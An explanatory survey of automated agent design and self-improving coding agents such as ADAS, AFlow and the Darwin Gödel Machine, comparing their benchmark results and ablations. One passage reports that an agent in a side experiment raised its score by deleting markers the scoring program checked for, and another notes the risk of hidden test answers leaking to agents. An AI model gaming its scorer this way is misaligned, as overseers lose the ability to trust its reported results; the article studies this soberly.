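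With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0 for self-consistency. ADAS averaged 67.2, less than a plain step-by-step prompt. But *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite order with the same model on five other tests, where ADAS averaged 54.2, AFlow 52.5 and the best hand-designed agent 53.6. In the paper's ADAS runs, 23% of the designs crashed or got every question wrong. The best design appeared around iteration 3 on average, and the code grew by about 524 characters per iteration without becoming more accurate. The paper's own method, which assembled agents almost at random from fixed components and learned nothing from earlier designs, averaged 55.0.

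Newer models have made simple methods harder to beat. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues ran six automatic design methods on models including GPT-5 in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026). On GPQA, GPT-5 with a step-by-step prompt scored 87.1% for $7, and a majority vote of five answers scored 87.4% for $46. ADAS scored 85.2% for $832, including the cost of the search. Half of the 14 final AFlow workflows they examined only repeated one prompt and combined the answers, much like self-consistency. With GPT-5, some methods beat voting on very hard maths questions, but ADAS led by less than a point.

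The agents in a workflow may not need to run separately. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent playing all the roles in a single conversation could match workflows whose agents all used the same model, at lower cost.

Scaffolds can still matter, however. Jwalapuram and colleagues also created a set of stock-trading problems that divide into separate steps, and designed an agent for them by hand. With GPT-5, this agent solved 96.5% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for voting and 20.2% for the ADAS agent. The ADAS search, which had only ten iterations, therefore missed a far better program.

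ADAS and AFlow both keep the designer fixed. The meta agent reads a growing archive, but its own instructions and code stay the same, which makes it a useful baseline in later experiments on self-improvement. Hu and colleagues point out that the same kind of search could improve the meta agent, since it is also an agent, but they left that for future work.

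## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own code, without a separate designer. A change that makes it a better programmer could therefore also help it make the next change. Hu, Lu and Clune, who had built ADAS, developed the system with colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, a research company, and published it in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

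Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score on a programming benchmark is also better at editing its own code, because that editing is itself a programming task. The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this assumption. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues note that the same reasoning does not hold outside programming. For example, an agent that evolved to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at changing its own code.

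### The starting agent

The first agent has just two tools, a command runner and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. The model decides when to use each.

The agent's main program, tools and helper functions are ordinary Python files in a folder, so the agent can edit them as it would any other code. Zhang and colleagues kept this first version simple so that any improvement would be clearly visible, but this also left some easy improvements available from the start.

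### One iteration

Each run had 80 iterations, and each iteration made one new agent. The iteration that produced agent 24 in the SWE-bench run shows how the process works.

The program first chose a parent from the archive. This parent had inherited an editor that could display selected lines of a file but could still change an existing file only by overwriting all of it.

A second model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnosed one of the parent's failures. o1 receives the parent's source code, the fault report, the log of the parent's attempt, the repair it produced, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It summarizes what happened, lists possible improvements to the agent, picks one and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. Its instructions say the improvement must be useful for any project. In this case the request was to remove the overwrite command and add one that replaces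 a single passage.

The parent treated the request like any other programming task, except that it had to change its own code. Running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it wrote a command called "str_replace", which takes an old passage and a new one. If the old passage occurs exactly once in the file, the command replaces it with the new one. Otherwise it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message. The parent also wrote five tests for the command.

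The program then ran the child on 10 benchmark tasks to check that it could still edit code. An agent that had lost this ability couldn't solve tasks or produce children, so the program discarded it. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) passed. The program scored the survivors on more tasks and added them to the archive, whether or not they beat their parents. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, and the search built many later agents from it. Each of them had str_replace from the start for editing its own files.

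Showing o1 the hidden tests is risky because its request could pass on the answers to the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they read through the logs and code changes and found no solutions written into the agents.

In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents' code, while o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved the benchmark tasks. The Polyglot score therefore measures how well a scaffold works with o3-mini and is only indirect evidence of how well Claude would edit code with the same scaffold.

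### What the agent cannot change

An agent can edit its main program, tools and helper functions, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the scoring. Those three belong to an outer loop, which Zhang and colleagues' released code runs from a separate file from the one containing the starting agent. Agents can still cheat when the scoring code is separate. In a side experiment, one agent raised its score by deleting markers that the scoring program looked for.

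The request to o1 is also fixed. The parent decides how to carry out an improvement but doesn't influence how o1 chooses it. Zhang and colleagues used o1 for the diagnosis because it reasoned better than the other models available, but they saw no fundamental reason why an agent couldn't diagnose itself. In *Hyperagents*, they describe this step as a bottleneck, and their later system lets the agent rewrite it.

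The Darwin Gödel Machine is only partly self-referential, unlike Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, because its outer loop is fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this because they had limited computing resources. Properly testing a new rule for choosing parents, for example, would take many generations because the rule affects the whole search, while one round of testing can show whether a new tool helps.

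### The selection rule

The program gives every agent in the archive a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is the number of its working children, meaning those that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from almost 0 to almost 1 and equals 0.5 at a score of 50%. The second factor halves the weight after one working child, cuts it to a third after two, and so on. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves out agents with a perfect score, since they have no failures to learn from.

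Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 37.5% |
| 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 44.7% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17.8% |

The best agent isn't the most likely parent, because it already has four working children. Its chance of being chosen was 75% before it had any children and 60% after the first. Even the weakest agent has a better than one-in-six chance, and no agent's chance falls to zero.

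The curve rises fastest, proportionally, at low scores. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies the first factor by 2.5, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies it by less than 1.5. Small early improvements therefore strongly affect which agents the search builds on.

Broken children don't count towards n. An agent that has produced five broken children and no working ones keeps its full weight, so the rule doesn't penalize agents that are bad at editing themselves. The scores of an agent's working children don't affect its weight either. Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that is meant to correct this by judging an agent on its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants.

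### Scoring in stages

Testing every agent on hundreds of tasks would take a lot of computation, so the program gives more tasks to the promising ones. On SWE-bench, each child first attempts 10 tasks. Those that can still edit code attempt 50 more, and the stronger ones attempt another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, the program stops after the second stage.

Scores from the smaller sets are imprecise. An agent that solves 30% of such tasks in the long run will usually score between 18% and 42% on 60 tasks, and between 24% and 36% on 200. The selection rule doesn't take the number of tasks into account. The agent's weight is about eight times as large if it scores 42% as it is if it scores 18%, so luck can strongly affect how many children an agent has.

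The mix of tasks also changes from stage to stage. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects: Django (for websites), Sphinx (for documentation) and Astropy (for astronomy). Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks but none of the other 140. An agent's score can therefore rise or fall at the last stage just because it is better at one project than another.

### Results after 80 iterations

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
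|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gains are large compared with the imprecision of a single score. They also don't seem to depend on one lucky run, at least on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search three times and reached an average of 40.7% on the search tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Versions without self-editing, without an archive, or with a rule that always picked the best agent ended with lower scores.

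The two Polyglot rows suggest how much of the improvement was specific to the search tasks. The first agent did equally well on both sets, so the search tasks were not unusually hard or easy for it. The best agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark, which cut the gain from 24 points to 16.5. Some of the difference is probably luck, because picking the top scorer from many agents favors those that scored high by chance, and some may be adaptation to the 50 search tasks. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so it is only partly a held-out test. The main SWE-bench result has no such check, because all its tasks were used to choose between agents.

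Zhang and colleagues also compared the evolved agents with ones designed by people. OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks using the same version of Claude. It was then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, so the search had roughly matched a good human design but not surpassed it. On Polyglot, the first agent did worse than Aider, a popular programming assistant whose developers had used that benchmark for over a year, but the best evolved agent did much better.

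These results were obtained in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and models have improved greatly since then. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one tester used that model to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Better models may need less help from a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues observe that scaffolds for current programming benchmarks have become simpler, but they expect advanced tools, external memory and parallel attempts to remain useful for more complex work. In Live-SWE-Agent, another system that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

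### Six changes in the winning lineage

The best SWE-bench agent was six changes away from the first one. Zhang and colleagues published the code for each change:

1. **Checking the repair.** If the agent's repair is empty or changes only test files, the agent restores the original code and tries again, up to a total of three attempts.
2. **Viewing by line.** The editor can display a chosen range of lines.
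3. **Replacing a passage.** The str_replace command takes the place of overwriting a whole file. This is the change that produced agent 24.
4. **Shortening the conversation.** When the record of the work becomes too long for the model, the agent has the model summarize everything except the last two messages.
5. **Choosing between repairs.** The agent collects up to three valid repairs and runs regression tests on each, which check that existing features still work. A model then compares the repairs and picks one.
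6. **Remembering earlier attempts.** Before each new attempt, the agent shows the model its earlier repairs with their test results. It also picks the repair with the best test score automatically, and asks a model to choose only when there is a tie.

Several of these changes depend on earlier ones. The fifth keeps the first change's retry loop running after a valid repair, so that the agent has more than one repair to choose from. The sixth feeds that loop's output into the next attempt. The third, a change to the editor, modifies a file that the second had already changed. This is stronger evidence that changes accumulate than ADAS provided, because ADAS's designs had no single parent.

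Some of this was already in the starting code, which included functions for running regression tests and one that has a model choose between equally good repairs. The first agent didn't use these functions when it solved a task. The fifth change connected existing parts, which was probably easier than writing them.

The published scores are weak evidence of how much each change contributed. The lineage's score rose from 20.0% to 40.5% over the first three changes and by another 9.5 points over the last three. The scores don't show which of the first three mattered most. The later changes also let the agent make several full attempts at every task, so some of the final gain comes from extra computation.

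Zhang and colleagues present agents 6 and 24 as evidence that the details of an implementation can greatly affect performance. Both received a request for finer editing, but agent 6 kept the overwrite command and added two modes, one for editing by line number and one for replacing words. To use these modes, the model had to supply a structured list of actions. The editor also rejected any edit that changed too much of the file, or too much of its first or last three lines. Agent 6 scored 23.3%, compared with 40.5% for agent 24.

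The comparison is not quite fair because agent 6 changed the original editor, whereas agent 24 had already inherited the ability to view files by line. The scores also come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3% is 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200. The simpler command may well be better, but from these scores alone we can't separate its effect from that of whatever else agent 24 inherited.

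### Two drops in score

Two ancestors of the winning agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded both.

The selection rule makes such recoveries fairly likely. Suppose a parent that scores 20% has one working child, which scores 17%. Having that child halves the parent's weight, so if these are the only two agents in the archive, the child has a 60% chance of being chosen next. At scores this low, a first child can score about seven points less than its parent and still be more likely to be chosen.

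According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, some weaker ancestors were essential because they introduced features that led to breakthroughs in their descendants. This is possible, since a feature such as a retry loop may help little until the agent can compare the results. But the drops in score could also be noise, because an agent can easily lose a few points on 60 tasks without being any worse. In that case, the archive helped by keeping good agents that had unlucky scores. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing the same parents and children many more times.

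### The best Polyglot agent

The Polyglot search started from a similar agent and produced many of the same features, including finer editing and repeated attempts, although the two searches used different benchmarks and different models to solve the tasks. Its best agent can view a range of lines, replace a passage, insert text and undo an edit. It makes up to three attempts at each task and shows the model the test results of the earlier ones.

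A later agent in this lineage repaired an ancestor's rough method for judging test results. The first version of the code for repeated attempts measured success by counting certain words in the test output, including "ok", so a failed test that printed "not ok" counted as both a pass and a failure. A comment in the code described the method as a simple example that might need something more sophisticated. The descendant added separate procedures for reading Python, JavaScript and Rust test results, and kept the word count only as a fallback.

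The same lineage also passed on a flaw. The original insert command placed new text before a given line. A later change made it place the text after that line, but the command still rejected any line number below 1, so it could no longer add text at the top of a non-empty file. The agent had other ways to do this, and the flaw may not have lowered its benchmark score. Later agents inherited the flaw because selection acts on the whole agent, so a small defect can spread along with improvements.

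## Language models as a source of directed mutations

A language model writes nearly every change in Promptbreeder, ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its proposals are far from random. A mutation is directed if information about the problem makes helpful changes more likely than they would be by chance. This information can come from the model's training, the prompt or both. For example, the str_replace command in the Darwin Gödel Machine came from o1's diagnosis of a failed task.

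### Random mutation, Lamarckian inheritance and repeated sampling

Biological mutations are random in the sense that they arise whether or not they would help, so selection has to separate the few helpful ones from the rest. A language model seldom generates changes that make no sense, which leaves fewer useless ones for selection to remove.

Directed mutation, which concerns where new changes come from, is distinct from Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive traits their parents acquired. If a model adds a retry loop to an agent because the model's training data contained many such loops, the mutation is directed, but the parent agent acquired nothing. If an agent learns during a task that a certain website requires a login, and adds this to its successors' prompt, the inheritance is Lamarckian.

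Repeated sampling means asking a model for many independent solutions and keeping the best. *Language Model Crossover* gives a general formula for making a child:

x ~ g(X)

Here X is the set of parents, g is the operator and x is a child drawn at random from the results that g can produce. The operator is mutation when there is one parent, crossover when there are several, and plain sampling when there are none. A sampled solution can draw on everything the model learned in training, so it may reflect as much knowledge as a mutation does, but it inherits nothing from earlier attempts. Researchers therefore need to compare evolution with repeated sampling to find out what evolution adds.

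### Why a model's edits often run

Most random changes to a program's characters produce code that won't run. As *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) explains, genetic programming usually restricts mutation to larger pieces, such as a whole if/else statement. This keeps programs valid, but useful improvements often need several changes at once.

Lehman and colleagues tested this with a short function that computes whether the sum of four bits is odd or even. They introduced up to five bugs by misnaming the four variables and changing a 2 to a 3. Each operator then had one step to fix them all. With all five bugs present, a standard random operator failed in all 100,000 trials. The chances of the separate repairs multiply, so if each had a probability of 1 in 20, for example, all five would happen together about once in 3.2 million attempts.

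A small language model could repair all five bugs. It was trained on code changes that programmers had published on GitHub, along with their descriptions, and its prompt included the description "Fixed bugs." Adding more misnamed variables hardly affected its success, which fell only with the fifth bug, a different kind of mistake. The model also had an advantage over the random operator, which couldn't use the comment in the code that stated what the function should do.

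Lehman and colleagues' walking robots were a harder test, because the model had not been trained on robots described in that format. The search used MAP-Elites, which divides possible designs into a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. Most versions of the search found designs for nearly all of the 1,728 combinations of height, width and mass. The model's training still mattered, since its changes were more useful when the robot programs looked like ordinary Python.

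*Language Model Crossover* shows that a language model can produce heritable variation without being told to change anything. Given a few strings of 0s and 1s, a model wrote new strings that resembled them. When the original strings were nearly all 1s, the new ones were too. In a search for a string of ten 1s, however, this method succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while standard crossover and mutation succeeded in all 20. A language model's knowledge is of little use for that task. Such knowledge was more useful for finding a formula to fit data, where a model trained on scientific papers did better than a general model of similar size.

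### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch has a language model write variations on short pieces of code, then runs them and scores the results. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that it keeps the programs varied by evolving several populations, called islands, independently, and by periodically emptying the worst islands and refilling them with programs from the surviving ones. According to *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), FunSearch beat human-designed methods for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

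*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) recounts how AlphaEvolve extended the approach to larger algorithms and to hardware kernels, the low-level programs that run on specialized chips. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the systems that use MAP-Elites. Both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve take steps to preserve variety, which a language model doesn't reliably produce by itself.

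### Proposals that return to familiar forms

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured this problem by removing selection. They had a model change a small program, then change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid version. The programs controlled a character on a grid and were written in a simple language made for the purpose. They also compared the programs with details such as left and right removed, to separate changes of structure from changes of detail.

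Random mutation visited about 143 different structures in 300 steps, while the typical chain from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite visited about ten. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The model averaged 140 structures when asked for "exploratory modifications", almost as many as random mutation, but 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". Results also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached up to 225.

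Gurkan and colleagues didn't test whether the programs did anything useful, so these results don't show that random mutation is better. Staying close to a good solution can even help. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the models that did best in evolutionary searches tended to make local refinements, and that stronger models weren't always better at this. But when a search needs a new structure, a model that keeps returning to the same few structures may take a long time to produce one.

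### What 121 runs evolved

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined complete search histories instead of only the final scores. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using five language models and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and ten programming-contest problems. Because the runs evolved solution programs rather than agents, they provide only indirect evidence about systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

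The researchers sorted the changes into nine types. One edit can belong to several.

| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers such as step sizes and time limits |
| Local refinement | Adjusts part of an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component and keeps the existing ones |
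| Efficiency | Gets the same result with less computation |
| Bug fix | Corrects a mistake |
| Pruning | Removes a step or feature |
| Refactor | Reorganizes code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside software library |

Tuning numbers was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Compared with other edits, the odds of a higher score were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. The library result is the least certain, because it rests on 104 edits and the language model that labelled the edits agreed poorly with a human on that type. Tuning was still more common among the edits that set a new best score than among edits in general.

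About 30% of the lines added in a typical run restored something the same lineage had deleted. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value within five iterations, deleted it again and later brought it back. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected because the stock of deleted lines grows.

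The winning programs had few ancestors. The median winner was six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the programming contests, so most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the winner. The winner of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run was also six changes from the start. Several useful steps can still accumulate in a lineage this short.

To test whether the successes were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took the original prompts from 36 notable steps, most of them improvements, and sent each to a model ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. That conclusion may be too strong, because a program that scores a quarter lower than the original could well be worse than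 its parent, and they did not report the parents' scores.

They then tested how much of the progress on mathematics problems came from adjusting numbers in the programs. They took programs from the middle of runs and tuned up to eight numbers in each with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. With 24 trials per program, this improved 22 of 36 programs. Tuning matched or beat the run's final best score for 13 of the 15 programs compared. In one case, the whole run reached 0.521, while tuning a program from its middle reached 0.886. Tuning could therefore have replaced much of the late evolution with less computation, although it still needed a program whose structure the search had already found.

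The programming contests also had private tests, which the search did not use. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the first and final programs on these tests in 30 cases, and the private score fell in nine of them even though the public score had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 contest rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

### How well different models improve a scaffold

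*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to agents. Nine models each tried to improve the same initial scaffold, which had only a command-line tool and a way to submit an answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran all the resulting agents, so the scores reflect the quality of the scaffold. Each model had up to 20 rounds of testing on 160 tasks, and then Huang and colleagues tested its final scaffold on 448 others.

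| Who designed the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
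| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

All nine models improved the scaffold, and the best of the results nearly matched the human designs, which used a separate scaffold for each of the three kinds of task. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 4.8 by only 0.5 points, but each model had only one run, and in one of those runs the scores of three identical versions of a scaffold differed by up to 2.2 points.

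The choice of tasks may also have favoured some models. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which the better scaffolds in a sample of 12 tended to score higher. The three top-ranked models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, had designed nine of those scaffolds.

About four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain came from search tasks, for which it added web search and page-reading tools that the starting scaffold lacked. Office work needed more specialized procedures, and no model gained more than 3.3 points on it. The models could also use the web while they worked, so they may have looked up existing designs as well as relying on their training.

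In Evo-Bench, more rounds didn't always help. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the first set of tasks at round 10. At round 15 it added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the version it submitted scored 45.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced its best version at round 3 but submitted the one from round 15. Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version before submitting. The model that writes the changes also selects which to keep, so a low score can come from poor selection as well as poor mutations.

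Huang and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and then GLM-5.2 running the agent. The overall score rose each time, but one scaffold that Qwen3.7-Max designed for GLM-5.2 lowered GLM-5.2's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. A model that can draw on many useful designs can still produce one that doesn't suit another model.

### Evolving or retrieving

Many of these improvements look like ideas the model already knew. Search-and-replace is a standard feature of text editors, and an agent that has to find information online obviously needs web search. If the model could have written the final agent when first asked, the evolutionary search only retrieved what the model already knew and used more compute than asking it directly.

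Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, provide the best evidence for this view. They compared ShinkaEvolve with simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, allowing each method $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Another method matched or beat it on six by showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run, regardless of their scores. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The researchers also compared agent scaffolds for competition mathematics, and the one from ShinkaEvolve did no better than the one from repeated sampling. In El and colleagues' experiments with ADAS, independent designs also did as well as those based on earlier ones.

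Some of the knowledge that directs the mutations comes from the experimenters. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached the best result previously reported for the system in all three runs with the hints and in one of three runs without them.

A model can work out something new in a single attempt, without inheritance, so finding a solution without evolution doesn't mean that the model remembered it. The training data of the Gemini 2.5 models ended before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, yet repeated sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two of the nine problems.

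The opposite view is that evolution doesn't need unfamiliar parts. A model may be able to write thousands of techniques without being able to predict which will help a particular agent, and the tests supply that information. Suppose a good agent needs four features, and the model includes each one independently in one attempt out of ten. All four will appear together in about one attempt out of 10,000. A search that finds the features one at a time and keeps each one needs only about 40 attempts. This works if each feature raises the score, or if an archive preserves incomplete designs. But if the four features often appeared together in the model's training data, it may include them all in one attempt out of five, which makes evolution unnecessary.

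Gradual improvement may have mattered for AlphaEvolve's result on the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while the methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran reached between 402 and 438. They note that models' first answers usually don't extend the known constructions. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the difference can't be attributed to inheritance alone.

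Longer lineages aren't always better, even when evolution helps. *Evolution or Illusion?* compared many short runs with fewer long ones and found that the best balance depends on the task, the search strategy and the budget. The best number of iterations was often well below the number commonly used. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) divided 200 generations among one, two, five or ten separate runs. On its hardest task, all four arrangements did about equally well, though one long run and ten short ones gave the best results.

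Experiments could distinguish evolution from retrieval more directly. Researchers could give the same model, information and budget to a lineage and to a set of independent attempts. If both produce equally good agents on a held-out test, inheritance has added nothing. Researchers could also apply the last change in a winning lineage to the first agent. If that change helps only when the earlier ones are present, it builds on them. Choosing parents at random would show how much selection contributes. The replays in EvoTrace can't distinguish evolution from retrieval because their prompts still contained the results of earlier evolution.

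The clearest test would use a setting that the model couldn't have learned about in training, such as a new tool with undocumented quirks, so the useful information would have to come from the trials. The 2022 experiment with walking robots came close to this, as the search turned crude starting designs into capable walkers. But the model that wrote those changes was tiny by current standards, and a newer one might design a good walker at the first attempt. Newer models may therefore solve some problems in a single request that used to require evolution.

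## Whether improving the improver adds anything

The improver is the part of each system that writes new prompts or code. In ADAS it is a meta agent, which stays the same however many agents it designs. Promptbreeder's improver is a mutation-prompt, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's is a coding agent that edits itself. Both of these systems change the improver too, in the hope that later changes will be better. If changing the improver doesn't help, a fixed one would do just as well and be simpler.

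### Better agents, better improvers and acceleration

A system can produce better agents without becoming any better at producing them, as ADAS did in maths. A higher score on held-out tasks is enough to show that the agents are better.

To show that the improver has become better, researchers have to compare the new improver with the old one, starting both from the same agent and giving them the same tasks and number of attempts. A high final score isn't enough, because a mediocre improver can also reach one in a long search.

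Improvement that speeds itself up is harder still to show. Suppose an improver raises an agent's score by 10 points in 50 attempts, the improver it builds raises it by 15, and the next raises it by 16. Each is better than the last, but the gain from one improver to the next has fallen from 5 points to 1. Evidence of acceleration would have to cover several generations of improvers and show that each one's advantage over the last keeps growing when all use the same amount of computation.

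### What self-reference allows

One way to improve a fixed improver is to add a second system that modifies it, but the second system would then need a third to improve it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress in *Hyperagents*. Self-reference avoids the regress by letting the improver edit its own code.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applies the idea to a short program that improves other programs. The first version asks a language model for several improved versions of a solution and returns the best one. STOP then gives this program its own code to improve:

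I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by how much it improves solutions to other tasks. Each improver takes its own code as input and produces the next improver. STOP assumes that a program good at improving other solutions will probably be good at improving itself.

Gödel Agent (2024) is a single system that solves tasks and changes its own code as it runs. SICA, a self-improving coding agent built by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues in 2025, solves programming problems and edits its own files, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main difference is that these earlier systems have no open-ended archive and can get stuck on a mediocre design. To test this, they ran a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always modifies the best agent so far, as SICA does. It reached 39.7%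 on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system. This version imitated SICA's selection rule, so its score doesn't show how well SICA itself would do.

Even in Hyperagents, agents can't edit the language model, the tasks or the scoring.

### Removing parts of Promptbreeder

Fernando and colleagues removed four parts of Promptbreeder, one at a time, and compared each result with the full system. They call all four parts self-referential, but only one, hypermutation, rewrites the mutation-prompts during a run. The other three are the Lamarckian operator, the random choice of initial mutation-prompts, and the step that turns the problem description into varied initial task-prompts. These tests used populations of 10 units instead of 50.

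Removing any of the four components usually lowered fitness. Removing the varied initial task-prompts, which Promptbreeder writes before evolution starts, lowered it the most. On GSM8K, giving every unit the same initial mutation-prompt worked better than choosing the mutation-prompts at random.

A test on hate-speech classification, with only "Solve the Problem" as the description, gives a rough idea of how much the parts contribute. The full system scored 81.6%. It scored 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator, and 68.7% with that operator but none of the other three parts. Restoring hypermutation, which rewrites the mutation-prompts, raised this to 70.4%, and restoring the random mutation-prompts raised it to 73.7%. The 1.7-point gain from hypermutation could easily be chance.

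Hypermutation may also help by supplying new mutation-prompts, even if they don't get better from one generation to the next. The operator whose children most often outscored their parents was zero-order hypermutation, which writes a new mutation-prompt without using the old one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed modifier

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a more direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran a version that still kept an archive and built on improved agents, but the first agent, rather than the improved ones, made every change to the code.

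| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children still able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% | – |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Each agent modifies itself, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |

With a fixed modifier, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a better improver. Self-editing may account for the remaining 11 points, and for 10 points on Polyglot.

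Luck could account for some of this, since one search may happen to find a useful change early. The Polyglot result is the more reliable of the two because the full system's three runs on it gave similar scores, so a score of 28.0% would be very unusual for that system. It is unknown how much the fixed version's score varies from run to run.

The last column is more direct evidence of the improver's quality, because it counts failed edits. In the full system, about half the children could still edit code, compared with about a third when the first agent made every change. One likely reason is that the first agent's crude editor had to overwrite a whole file to change one line, which gives many chances to break something. If so, much of the full system's advantage was a one-time gain from removing a handicap that the experimenters had built in.

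Self-editing alone didn't help in the Darwin Gödel Machine. When agents modified themselves without an archive, only 32.5% of the children could still edit code, the same share as with the fixed modifier. Without an archive, a bad change also damages the agent that makes the next change, whereas an archive lets the search go back to an agent that still edits well.

### Is a better programmer a better self-modifier?

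The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on agents that are better at coding also being better at modifying their own code. The two tasks have much in common. In both, an agent reads a request, finds the relevant files, changes them and tests the result, so an editing tool like str_replace should help with either.

But self-improvement also requires deciding what to change, which the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves to o1. The benchmark doesn't test this skill, because its tasks already specify what is wrong.

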